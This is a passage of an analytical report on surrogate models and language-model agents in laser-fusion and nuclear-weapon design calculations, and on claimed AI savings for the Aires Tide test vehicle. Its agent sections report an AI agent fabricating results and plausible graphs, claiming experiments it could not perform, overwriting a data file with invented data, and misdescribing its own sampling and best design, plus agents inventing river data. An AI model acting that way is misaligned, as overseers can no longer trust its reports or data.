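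Suppose the designers then do four rounds of checking and retraining, with 250 full runs in each. Finally, they rerun the best 50 designs on a mesh with cells half as wide, which takes about sixteen times as much computing per run.

| Stage | Runs | Machine-hours per run | Total so far | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Checking and retraining | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 50 times |
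| Final runs on a finer mesh | 50 | 160 | 28,000 | about 36 times |

More rounds would reduce the saving further, and reusing the surrogate for a second study would increase it. If the surrogate never becomes accurate enough, the designers will have used the training hours and still have to do the full runs.

Kustowski and colleagues needed about a million evaluations for a single analysis, so they trained a surrogate model on about 30,000 simulations, or roughly one simulation for every 33 evaluations.

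These ratios overstate the benefit a little, since hardly anyone would have done the million runs without a surrogate. A designer would probably have run a few hundred cases chosen by experience. The surrogate therefore often allows a much wider search with a similar amount of computing, but the project does not necessarily finish any sooner.

### Active learning: choosing the next run

Spreading simulations evenly across the possible designs wastes most of the computing effort. The Imperial team began with about 12,500 one-dimensional runs, and 97% of them simulated poor designs that would probably not ignite even with a laser as large as Livermore's.

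In active learning, designers use the surrogate's predictions to choose the next runs. They can pick points where the prediction is most uncertain, which improves the surrogate, or most promising, which improves the design. Most schemes do some of both. Crilly and colleagues calculated the probability that each random candidate would score above a threshold, and favoured those with higher probabilities. This gave them about 1,000 more designs in the promising region.

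They then moved to two-dimensional simulations, which took 200 times as much computing time per run. They reran some of the promising designs, kept most of each network's layers fixed, and retrained only the last two on the new results. This is transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on plentiful data for a related problem with little data. In the active-learning loop, they needed only about 128 more two-dimensional runs to explore the good designs, and none of those runs tested a poor design. The 128 runs took roughly 25,600 core-hours, about twice as much as the 12,500 earlier runs. Doing all 12,500 in two dimensions would have taken 2.5 million core-hours.

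The design that performed best in one-dimensional simulations failed in two-dimensional ones, which take more computing time, because growing ripples destroyed its fuel shell. A slightly different design stayed intact. A surrogate model trained only on the one-dimensional runs would have pointed to the wrong design, because a surrogate reproduces the errors of the code it is trained on.

### Inverse design: starting from the result

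Inverse design starts with the outcome a designer wants and looks for inputs that would produce it. One way is to try different inputs in an ordinary surrogate model until its prediction matches the target. Another is to train a network that takes an outcome as input and outputs a design. This second approach is harder because some outcomes are impossible and several designs may give the same outcome, in which case a carelessly trained network may blend two good designs into a bad one.

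*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) applies the second approach to laser pulses. The researchers trained a model on simulations and then adjusted it with data from real experiments. They used all 300 real pulses recorded to date, setting aside 30% for testing. On those test pulses, the error in the implosion's outcome was 8.8%.

Nobody has yet fired a pulse that the model proposed, so the researchers presumably used their surrogate to estimate what the proposed pulses would do. The surrogate had its own 8% error on the experimental data. The result is encouraging for a method with so little real data, but a test on new laser shots could give a different figure.

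*Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025) sharply criticizes the surrogates common in laser fusion. Many predict only a few summary numbers, such as an average over the whole implosion, and very different implosions can share an average. The usual networks also have no built-in rule that causes precede effects, so a late part of the laser pulse could influence the prediction for an earlier moment. Both faults are a particular problem in inverse design, where the network has only the summary numbers to work from.

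### Learned interatomic potentials and other materials models

There may be few measurements of how a material behaves at extreme temperatures and pressures. Researchers can calculate the behaviour from quantum mechanics, but only for small groups of atoms over very short times. For 20 years they had to choose between these accurate simulations and much larger ones that used cruder approximations of the forces between atoms, according to Danny Perez, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted in the lab's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025).

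A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for the quantum calculation. It takes the positions of the atoms and estimates their energy and the forces on them. A simulation program uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then recalculates the forces and repeats. Each step takes far less computation than a quantum calculation, so the program can follow many more atoms over longer simulated times.

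Before Venado moved to the classified network, Perez's team could generate the quantum data and train a new potential on it within 24 hours. The calculations for each potential would otherwise have taken weeks. The team had also automated the choice of training data, which used to take experts several rounds of work.

In *Information-entropy-driven generation of material-agnostic datasets for machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Subramanyam and Perez (2024) describe a program that selects arrangements of atoms for training data. It starts with a random arrangement, shifts the atoms to add as much variety as possible to the existing collection, and keeps the arrangement only if the collection becomes more varied. The program produced 30,349 arrangements that researchers can rescale for different elements.

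To make the test hard, the team then trained the potential on only about 8,000 arrangements of atoms and tested it on about 22,000. For tungsten, the typical energy error was 54 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on the training cases and 63 on the test cases. The small gap suggests that the potential had not merely memorised its examples. Its accuracy on practical properties was uneven. The predicted energy needed to remove one atom from the crystal was within 0.3% of the quantum value, but one measure of stiffness was off by 23%. The team had not tuned the potential for production use, and a version with different weighting got the stiffness nearly right.

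In *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026) compared carefully chosen training data with random samples for carbon, silicon and salt. With 800 training arrangements of atoms, the chosen sets gave energy errors about 3 to 10 times lower on test cases like the training data. But on a separate test of more ordinary carbon structures, the errors in forces and stresses were larger than with random sampling, because the chosen set contained too many distorted arrangements. When the researchers filled a fifth of it with ordinary ones, the force and stress errors matched those from random sampling, and the energy errors stayed low.

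Another Los Alamos team used Venado to train a surrogate for how solid materials break. *Developing a Foundation Model for Predicting Material Failure* (Lawrence, Viswanathan and O'Malley, 2024) describes a network with up to 3 billion parameters, designed to handle many materials and simulation codes without retraining for each. By the paper's formula, doubling the network's size cuts its error by about two-thirds, whereas doubling a language model's size often cuts its error by only about 30%.

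The largest version covers a plastic-bonded explosive, tungsten, steel, shale and aluminium, and predicts the pattern of cracks and the time to failure. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers such predictions crucial to weapons work, which involves metals and explosives that break apart very quickly. The laboratory described the results as preliminary in its announcement and gave no error figures. In some cases, networks with only millions of adjustable numbers also worked well across materials, so a larger network isn't always necessary.

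### Correcting simulations with experiments

Even a neural network that imitates a simulation code perfectly will reproduce the code's errors. Experimental data can correct the network, but experiments are scarce. The National Ignition Facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, far too few to train a large network from scratch.

Livermore again uses transfer learning. Researchers train a network on plentiful simulations, then retrain part of it on the few experiments available. Brian Spears, who led the laboratory's work on these methods, told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) that the model combines the theory from the simulations with corrections from real results.

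Humbird and Peterson tested how well this might guide a series of fusion shots. They ran 2,000 simulations, varying four inputs, and trained neural networks on the results. In place of real experiments, they used randomly distorted simulation results with 5% noise, and they repeated the test with many different distortions. After each mock shot, they retrained only the network's last layer, then used the network to choose the next shot.

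This method reached 90 to 95% of the highest possible yield in about 20 shots. The traditional practice of adjusting a few multipliers in the code until it matches past shots levelled off at around 70 to 80% when the distortions were complicated. A network trained on the pretend experiments alone reached 85%, so the 2,000 simulations added only 5 to 10 percentage points. Real experiments may differ from the code in ways that the invented distortions did not cover.

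### The forecast of the 2022 ignition shot

Livermore tested these methods in December 2022, with the first fusion shot to achieve ignition (more energy out than in). The modelling team finished a forecast in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* described the forecast soon afterwards, and the team published a study of it in *Science* in August 2025.

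The forecast depended on a model of what goes wrong in a shot. Two shots of the same design can give very different results because capsules have defects and the laser fires slightly differently each time. Kustowski and colleagues trained a surrogate on the 30,000 simulations mentioned earlier, varying eight inputs that represented such faults, including uneven compression, mistimed shocks and capsule material mixing into the fuel. They then inferred which faults could have produced the measurements from past shots. Their main data came from a record shot in August 2021, which produced 1.35 megajoules, and the three attempts to repeat it that they list.

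The new design had a thicker capsule and used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy instead of 1.9. Training a new surrogate would have required another 30,000 simulations, but the team might have only two weeks between seeing a design and making a prediction. They instead ran a few dozen simulations at carefully chosen points and used transfer learning to adapt the old surrogate. They assumed that the new shot would have the same range of faults as the old ones and calculated the resulting range of yields.

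The forecast gave the new design a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It projected a yield two to three times the 2021 record. The shot produced 3.15 megajoules, about 2.3 times the record and towards the upper end of the model's most likely range, which contained half of the total probability.

Other accounts give different probabilities. The team's 2023 presentation gave 48% for the new design and 7% for the old one. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports 74% from the *Science* study, but the leaders almost certainly saw a different figure in 2022. Kelli Humbird, a co-author, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. This is an increase in the probability that the model assigns to a known outcome, which is much easier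 to achieve than a good forecast, and not the gain in accuracy that Gizmodo describes.

The original 50% estimate is weak evidence by itself, since it would have looked equally reasonable if the shot had failed. The predicted range of yields was a stricter test, and the actual yield fell within it. Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and the team planned to test the model on further shots. Kustowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design agreed with the predictions. Those results are better evidence than the first success, though they concern the same design.

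The team needed this statistical work because results vary so much from shot to shot. The record shot of April 2025, which yielded 8.6 megajoules, repeated an improved target design that had previously yielded about 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Even with surrogates, the analysis took more than 30 million processor-hours, according to Gizmodo.

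### Outside the training cases

A surrogate usually works well between its training cases, which is called interpolation. Beyond them it may fail without any warning.

A surrogate can be wrong outside the range of its training data. Suppose a code's results rise steadily from 100 at setting 1 to 150 at setting 6. A surrogate trained on this range might predict 180 at setting 9, but if a new physical effect starts at setting 7, the true result could be 60. The held-back test cases would not reveal the error, since they also come from settings 1 to 6, and the spread among several networks might not either, because they were all trained on the same kind of data. A physics code has errors too, but its equations still conserve mass and energy in unfamiliar conditions. An ordinary neural network has no such constraint unless its designers build one in.

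Subramanyam and Perez warn that machine-learned potentials can suffer "catastrophic failures" where training data are scarce or missing, even when the measured test errors are small. When they tested several published carbon potentials on nine crystal structures, three gave unphysical results, mostly for structures that their developers had never claimed to cover. Measured errors also depend heavily on the test data. The typical energy error of their own tungsten potential was between 15 and 44 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on datasets from three other groups, but 63 on their own more varied dataset.

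It is also easy to overestimate how well a training set covers its range. With eight inputs, the Imperial team's 12,500 runs are equivalent to a grid with just over three values for each input, so a sudden change in behaviour could fall between the points.

Designers can make a surrogate more reliable by staying close to known cases, but this limits how original a design the search can find. Humbird and Peterson considered only new shots close to the best one so far, because they did not trust either of their methods to extrapolate. The 2022 forecast also concerned a fairly small change from a design that the facility had already fired several times, and the team ran new simulations to cover the change.

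Running the full code on the best candidates shows where the surrogate disagrees with it. If the code lacks an important effect, though, the two may agree and both be wrong. A fusion team can discover such an error by firing the laser, but warhead designers have no equivalent test of a complete weapon.

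## What can language-model agents do in a design calculation?

A search program with a surrogate model can look for designs unattended, but a designer still has to turn a loose aim into a number that a computer can maximise, choose which inputs to vary, write the input files and job scripts, find out why some runs crashed, read the plots and decide what to try next. Much of this work is clerical, though some of it takes physics judgement. Language-model agents can now do a good part of it from a request in ordinary English.

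A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to connect it to the simulation. The program sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as one that submits jobs and one that plots results. If the model's reply contains a call to a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then writes its next reply. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a step limit. In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model get different instructions and tools and pass messages to one another.

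The simulation code still calculates the physics. In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model could reach a good design by reasoning alone. They think it needs "verifier tools", here simulations, which can show that an attractive idea doesn't work.

### URSA at Los Alamos

URSA stands for Universal Research and Scientific Agent. Los Alamos published it in June 2025 as open-source software with five agents:

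- The planning agent drafts a list of steps, criticises and revises it, and puts the approved version into a fixed format.
- The execution agent writes and runs code and operates other programs, including simulations.
- The research agent searches the web and summarises the results.
- The hypothesiser stages a debate in which one copy of the model proposes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third argues as a competitor would.
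- The literature agent finds research papers and summarises their text and figures.

Its main test was to design a fusion capsule with two nested shells that would produce as many neutrons as possible from a fixed laser pulse, by changing the thickness of the capsule's layers. The hypothesiser, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, received the full text of a published paper on a related type of capsule and suggested a starting design. The execution agent, running on o1, then ran Helios, a one-dimensional simulation code, and the researchers told it ten times in a row to find a design with a higher yield.

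The first capsule produced no yield, but URSA passed the researchers' target and reached a near-optimal design in fewer than ten runs. The usual method for such problems is Bayesian optimisation, a form of active learning. It needed 47 runs to match URSA in the best of four attempts starting from 10 random designs, and 65 starting from 50.

The comparison favours URSA because the Bayesian optimiser started with no information about fusion, whereas the agent had the paper, what o1 had learned in training, and a hint in the prompt about the yield it should be able to reach. Human designers use background knowledge too, so this is a real advantage, but an optimiser that started from the paper's design might have closed much of the gap. The team also tried each method only a few times. Helios is one-dimensional, so it can't model the kind of ripples that destroyed the best one-dimensional design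 in the Imperial College study.

In another test, the planning and execution agents received 484 finished Helios runs and a request for two surrogate models. They prepared the data, trained both models, and measured their accuracy and uncertainty. The prompt contained a deliberately wrong name for a data column, and the agents found the right one.

URSA also fabricated results and data. While the team was developing the capsule test, the link to Helios was faulty. The execution agent noted that it couldn't use the code, but still wrote a report with a plausible graph of improving results and an invented best design. In a test on metal alloys, URSA planned to make samples and test them at low temperatures, then reported that it had done so. It kept doing this even after the researchers repeatedly told it that it could not perform experiments. On one attempt at the surrogate test, its code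 hit an error related to the data file, and it overwrote the file, which the team had backed up, with made-up data in the right format.

Before URSA runs a command, a language model checks whether the command is safe. But the model is instructed to assume that Python programs are safe because they come from a trusted source, even though the agent may have just written them. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend running such agents away from sensitive data, with as few permissions as possible, and keeping a log that doesn't depend on the language model.

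### One capsule, from request to simulated ignition

In October 2025 a team from Livermore, with one member each from Los Alamos and Sandia, published a more elaborate system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA). The team built it around MARBL, a Livermore multiphysics code. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino et al., 2025) describes the language models only as frontier reasoning models, which the team did not train further.

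A design passes through the system in six steps:

1. The user types a goal in plain language. The planning agent breaks it into tasks for the other agents.
2. The simulation agent edits the input files for MARBL.
3. The job-management agent sends the runs to the supercomputer, monitors them and restarts any that fail. Training a surrogate typically takes about 3,000 runs.
4. The inverse-design agent collects the results and calls a tool that trains a surrogate, named Professor, on them. The training takes about an hour on four processors.
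5. The inverse-design agent sends Professor a new capsule design. Professor returns an image showing how hot and dense the fuel would get, with a curve marking the conditions for ignition.
6. The language model interprets the image, compares the candidates and proposes more. The loop then returns to step 5, or to step 2 if the agents need new simulations.

In the published example, the user asked for 20 varied designs and told the system to wait for approval before testing them. One of the 20 crossed the ignition curve. Eight returned no result, and the agent suggested that the solver might have failed at extreme settings. For the second batch, the agent proposed some designs close to the successful one and some farther away. Fifteen of those 20 crossed the curve, as did all 20 in the final batch.

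The agent's account of this work contains errors. It reported that it had chosen the first 20 designs by Latin hypercube sampling, a standard method that shuffles each input independently. But in the first ten designs all five inputs increase together, which covers much less of the possible range. It also named one capsule as the best and credited it with the record fuel density, though the same capsule had scored about 14% lower in the final batch, a difference as large as the whole spread among those 20 designs. The agent was probably reading the numbers off images. A search with such errors can still find a broad region of good designs, but the agent's choice of a single best design means little.

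Shachar and colleagues did not compare the agent with another method, and they acknowledge that a traditional optimiser would also have succeeded. They see the agent's advantage as flexibility, since a user can change the aim in a sentence or give it the latest findings from the literature. They don't report running the winning capsule through the full MARBL code again, so "ignition" here means that the surrogate's estimate crossed a curve. They write that the system would need calibration against experiments and a proper treatment of uncertainty before anyone could use such a design on a real laser.

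### MADA on a supercomputer

By March 2026 the team had connected MADA to the tools that the laboratories use for large simulations. Menon, Jekel and colleagues ran it on Tuolumne, a smaller counterpart to El Capitan (*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, 2026). This version of MADA had a planning component, the job-management and inverse-design agents, and a new geometry agent, which writes commands for the Livermore and Sandia programs that divide a shape into a mesh. Language models often miss details in technical drawings, so the geometry agent gets a written list of every corner, edge and surface when it uses the Sandia program.

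Menon and colleagues gave it three problems, all about instabilities in which small ripples between two materials grow.

For the first problem, MADA used o3 and a simplified open-source code called Laghos to look for conditions that keep the ripples small. It tried 20 designs, then 20 more near the best one, and improved the score by about 10%. The study took about 40 minutes, nearly all of it simulation time. Menon and colleagues estimate that such a study typically takes an expert days, but they didn't time an expert doing one. An expert who could reuse scripts from a similar study would presumably be much faster.

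The second problem used a surrogate instead of the simulation. Five MADA searches, again with o3, were compared with 100 searches by a gradient method, which keeps changing the inputs in whichever direction improves the result. When the aim was to minimize a jet of metal, all five MADA searches found the best answer in under 40 evaluations, while many of the gradient searches got stuck on worse ones. But the best answer was a flat surface with no ripples to grow, which a physicist would know before starting and a language model could easily guess. When the aim was to maximize the jet, none of the five MADA searches found the best answer, and many of the gradient searches did at least as well.

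The third was a campaign of 1,800 MARBL runs with GPT-5.4 as the language model. It had ten inputs, two of which set the pattern of the initial ripples. After 200 runs, the two best designs, A and B in the table, had different ripple patterns. The agent proposed refining each design and trying each with the other's pattern.

| Study | Runs | Best mixing score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 200 | 0.0244 |
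| Design A, refined | 1,000 | 0.0202 |
| Design B, refined | 420 | 0.0204 |
| Design A with B's pattern | 120 | 0.0329 |
| Design B with A's pattern | 60 | 0.0179 |

The smallest study produced the best result, which would have been missed by only refining the two leading designs. This is the clearest case in these papers of an agent contributing an idea as well as labour. The idea is modest, since a statistician planning the campaign would probably have tested the combinations routinely. The team also didn't give a conventional optimiser the same 1,800 runs, so the result doesn't show that the agent searched better than existing software would have.

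Early experiments with full autonomy went badly because the agents wasted computing time on poorly conceived runs. In the 1,800-run campaign, a person had to approve each follow-up study before it started. The agents made fewer errors with tools that each did one narrow job. Most of the set-up work was writing the connections between the language model and each code, and other projects can reuse those connections.

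Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report describes MADA as "semi-autonomous", which fits this experience. It also mentions a "specially trained" language model, but Menon and colleagues used the models as supplied and put specialist knowledge into the prompts and tools. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable, although the laboratory may have tried both approaches. Anyone can now download the software, according to the laboratory's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026).

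### Newer models and longer tasks

The results with o1 and o3 understate what agents can do today, because OpenAI has since released several stronger generations of models. Los Alamos has tested some of these models, and the results were mixed but clearly better.

In July 2026 the laboratory added to URSA an agent that simulates materials atom by atom. It selects a published model of the forces between atoms, writes the input script, runs the simulation and corrects its own errors. In *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations*, Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on GPT-5 and compared its results for aluminium with those of an established toolkit. Given one-line requests, the agent closely matched the toolkit's values for how strongly the atoms bind together and how much the metal expands when heated.

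The agent had more trouble with the melting point. It gave 868 kelvin, plus or minus 5, while the toolkit gave 934, plus or minus 20. The researchers think the language model lacked information about the toolkit's method. When they spelled out the method in the prompt, the agent gave values between 947 and 950 kelvin, which are consistent with the toolkit's. The first answer was 7% below the toolkit's, but its error bar is more worrying, because the discrepancy was about 13 times as large. A weapons laboratory that divides margins by uncertainties could not use such an estimate.

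In October 2026 Los Alamos and Nvidia published a test of 22 language models on laser fusion, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026). Each model answered 250 questions from specialists three times, without internet access, and three language models graded the answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 69.2 out of 100. Every model did worst on numerical calculations. The graders found critical errors, such as wrong units or an incorrect equation, in 58 to 71% of those answers, depending on the model. An agent that uses a program for the arithmetic still has to choose the right equation.

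The models also had trouble choosing an equation for a harder question about how a ripple grows, because a simple formula works at first and then stops applying. None of the four top-ranked models calculated the later size correctly, and only two of their answers included a warning that the formula no longer applied. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, calculated the size correctly after the researchers reworded the question to describe the change.

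GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on a longer task that let it use tools. The researchers gave it three references and asked under what conditions a plasma of hydrogen and boron could sustain fusion. It derived the equations, wrote and debugged a program, and checked its fusion rates against a published graph, from which they differed by at most 2.44%. It also pointed out, unprompted, that one of the supplied formulas left out an effect that matters at the high temperatures involved. Fusion scientists read its report closely and found the results consistent with its assumptions. Radha and colleagues still consider expert review essential, but the report was so dense that it was hard to review.

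A single success doesn't show how often an agent would finish such a task. The best figures on completion rates come from Earth science. *KISS* (2026) describes 3,000 attempts by ten coding agents to simulate river flow in China, a job with 14 stages. The two best agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, completed it 84% of the time, and the worst completed it 33% of the time. The accuracy requirement for the final result was fairly lenient.

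Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. If the stages are independent, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time will finish all 14 only 23% of the time. To finish 84% of the time, it has to get each stage right almost 99% of the time. The agents also had carefully prepared instructions and tested tools. Without these, none of them was reliable, and some invented river data and presented it as simulation output, much as URSA had done with Helios a year earlier.

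Agents with suitable tools are already in regular use in neighbouring fields. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that they moved from proof of concept to working systems in nuclear and particle physics during 2025 and 2026. One of them, GRACE, has optimised the designs of several particle detectors.

### From fusion capsules to warheads

URSA and MADA searched for better inputs to existing codes, on open research problems that people had defined. The agents found no new physics. MADA came closest when it concluded that ripples of alternating sign produce a bigger jet than a uniform displacement of the surface, which anyone familiar with the instability would expect. The papers on the two systems report no experiments on agent-designed capsules, and none concerns a warhead.

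Fusion research is still the closest public evidence for weapon work. Fusion and weapon calculations share much of their physics, and the two fields overlap in people and funding. All three weapons laboratories contributed to MADA, and part of its funding came from NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which also pays for weapon codes. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* lists the design of "mission-relevant, high-energy-density experiments", including fusion, among MARBL's strengths.

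The computers overlap too. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the MADA team was already using both El Capitan and Tuolumne, and that the system could turn a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule into thousands of simulations. The laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* describes an earlier Livermore project that developed automated fusion design specifically for El Capitan. Luc Peterson, a Livermore physicist who co-wrote the transfer-learning study of fusion shots, is now prototyping an AI-driven design system there that can run millions of detailed simulations, according to a workshop report, *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026).

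Much of MADA would therefore carry over to weapon work. The agents that plan studies, submit jobs and compare results don't depend on a particular physics code, and Menon and colleagues designed the system so that users can swap codes. The laboratories may already have used it for weapon work on a classified machine without announcing it. Whether the agents would perform as well there is much less certain.

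One reason is that language models are trained on a great deal of writing about fusion. URSA's quick start depended on a published paper and on what o1 had learned from the open literature, while most of the literature on weapon design is secret. A laboratory can give an agent classified documents to read or train a model on them. Radha and colleagues tried such training with open fusion papers. They trained a mid-sized Nvidia model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on questions and answers, which raised its score on their test by 10.7 points, to about 40. It still scored far below the leading general-purpose models, and it did worse than before on 53 of the 250 questions. Even so, they think this kind of training will very likely be important in proprietary fields, where a general-purpose model has had little to learn from.

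The published problems were also small, with four to ten inputs and simulations that took 5 to 30 minutes. A detailed three-dimensional weapon calculation takes far longer, so an agent would get fewer attempts and each bad choice would waste more computing time. But an agent that needed fewer runs would also save more of it. The goal of a warhead design is harder to specify too. The fusion agents each maximised or minimised a single score, whereas a warhead must meet requirements for safety, size, service life and ease of manufacture together, and some of these are difficult to include in a simulation.

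Security would be another difficulty. After the incident with the overwritten file, the URSA team advised keeping agents away from important or sensitive data. An agent helping with a weapon calculation would have to work with such data, so the laboratory would need to rely on backups, tight permissions and independent logs instead.

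## How much time and money has AI saved so far?

There is no public figure for the time or money that AI has saved on a warhead. People usually cite two other claims instead. NNSA says it developed Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle, seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than by traditional methods. The team did work unusually fast, but those figures combine the effects of AI and 3D printing. The laboratories have also reportedly made their warhead design calculations 20 times faster. A large speedup is likely, but it probably comes from a new supercomputer.

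### What the Aires Tide team built

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle, 11 feet tall at full size. Instead of a warhead, it carries instruments that record the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories and the Kansas City plant designed, built and tested several versions between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

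NNSA (2026) announced the Aires Tide vehicle in June and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission. But according to Sandia's dates, the work began the month before President Trump signed the order that created the mission. Genesis therefore can't have started the project, though it may have brought it computing time and attention.

AI did much the same job here as in the fusion studies. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said the team connected a language model to its simulation tools. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it heat up in flight, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and return several options. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which is presumably o3, the model already on Venado. *This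 Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) confirms that it was a commercial frontier model on air-gapped classified machines.

Sandia credits AI tools with the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of its sensors and the power buses that distribute electricity. AI also helped the team make the vehicle more resistant to heat and stress. The engineers set the vehicle's requirements and, judging by Turner's account, chose among the AI's proposals. It isn't clear how many proposals they rejected or reworked, so Sandia's description of the vehicle as "AI-designed" may overstate the AI's role.

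The sites divided the rest of the work. Livermore contributed simulation expertise and used AI to optimise the payload, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Its El Capitan supercomputer modelled heat flow and vibration. Los Alamos supplied the Venado supercomputer, but the role of Los Alamos engineers in the design is less clear. Sandia assembled and tested small versions of the vehicle, some of them in its wind tunnels. The Kansas City plant's New Mexico branch 3D-printed the full-size metal vehicle.

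| Version | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Carbon-fibre prototype | The team printed it in January 2026 |
| Smaller versions | Sandia printed, assembled and tested them |
| Two smaller vehicles, at least one of them half-scale | The team dropped them over Utah in May 2026 |
| 11-foot version in Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy | It went on display on the National Mall in Washington in June 2026 |

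For the drops, a hydrogen balloon carried the vehicles to about 32,000 feet above the Army's Dugway Proving Ground. Flight controls kept them stable as they fell, and sensors measured shock and vibration. NNSA counts both flights as successes, and the team recovered one of the vehicles.

These were fairly gentle tests. An object dropped from 32,000 feet reaches at most about 980 miles per hour, even with no air to slow it. A payload that Los Alamos sent up on a small rocket in November 2025 could come down at more than 2,000 miles per hour, and a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere several times faster than that. A half-scale vehicle also has only an eighth of the full-size volume. The drops showed that the team could quickly build something that flew and returned data, but not that a structure laid out by AI would survive re-entry. Engineers got re-entry vibration data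 for the W93 by flying a sounding rocket, which is a small research rocket, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*.

### Seven times faster and 15 times cheaper

Sandia gives a schedule of five months for Aires Tide and about two years for the usual process, a factor of about 4.8. NNSA gives a factor of seven. For that to be right, the usual process would have to take 35 months rather than two years, or Aires Tide would have to have taken less than three and a half months rather than five.

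The speedup also depends on which end date is used. NNSA describes the project as going from system design to flight testing, but the drops came about two months after Sandia's five-month period ended. Counting from the beginning of October to the half-scale drop on May 19 gives about seven and a half months, which reduces the speedup to a factor of 3.2. The two-year figure is Sandia's estimate of how long such work would normally take, and Sandia does not tie it to any particular earlier vehicle.

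NNSA may have measured only the manufacturing of the vehicles rather than the whole project. It made its comparison with "traditional manufacturing", and Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratories were producing the vehicles "in weeks, at 15 times lower costs". Both phrases fit making a vehicle better than designing one. If NNSA did measure only manufacturing, seven and 4.8 could both be correct, but its figures would have little to do with AI, because the biggest change in manufacturing was the printer.

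The cost claim is even harder to check because it came without a dollar figure for either side of the comparison. The size of the saving depends heavily on which costs are counted. Suppose, hypothetically, that a conventionally made fuselage costs $1.5 million and a printed one costs $100,000. The printed fuselage is 15 times cheaper. But if engineering, sensors and flight tests add $3 million either way, the whole project costs $3.1 million instead of $4.5 million, which is only about 1.5 times cheaper. The total could also include or omit supercomputer time and the salaries of staff at four sites.

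Turner told SIGNAL Media that the new method is "substantially faster and less expensive" and that the team has data for comparing its time and cost with earlier work, but he gave no numbers. Trade press articles such as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) repeated the factors of seven and 15 without giving a baseline. The laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing Turner's data.

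### How much of it was AI?

Even with a firm baseline, the project would not reveal what AI contributed, because the team changed several things at once.

The most obvious saving came from printing. The team made the 11-foot cone as seven nested pieces so the printer could build them all at once, and finished the structure in less than six days. Turner said that with standard manufacturing the job "would take us forever" and cost much more. Commercial printing firms could not print at the size and speed the team needed.

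The organisation of the work also changed in the middle of the project, when Sandia and the Kansas City plant opened a joint manufacturing centre, CAMINO, in February 2026. It brings in production engineers while a part is still being designed, so they can catch features that would be hard to make. Sandia Lab News' *NNSA, Sandia, KCNSC cut ribbon on CAMINO* (2026) credits this arrangement with shortening development and does not mention AI.

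Aires Tide was also easier to develop than hardware for a weapon programme. Sandia built it as a concept demonstrator and does not intend to produce it, so the team presumably had fewer requirements to meet and fewer reviews to pass. Turner called the approach "a crazy variation from our typical way of doing things". It was the flagship demonstration for Genesis, and people tend to respond quickly to requests about flagship projects. Neither NNSA nor Sandia has said how many people worked on it, so comparing only the months taken may miss a difference in staffing.

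An invented example shows why the total saving can't settle the matter. Suppose somebody had built the vehicle four times, with and without each technology:

| | Conventional manufacturing | 3D printing |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 months | 8 months |
| With AI | 18 months | 5 months |

Here AI saves six months with conventional manufacturing (24 to 18) and three months with printing (8 to 5), and printing accounts for most of the improvement in either case. If the 8 and the 18 were swapped, AI would save 16 months with conventional manufacturing and 13 with printing, and would account for most of the improvement. Sandia has reported only the 24 and the 5, which are the same in both versions, so its figures don't show how much of the saving came from AI.

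Williams credits the combination of AI and 3D printing with solutions at "a fraction of the time and expense of traditional programs". This fairly describes the evidence, but it does not measure the savings from AI alone.

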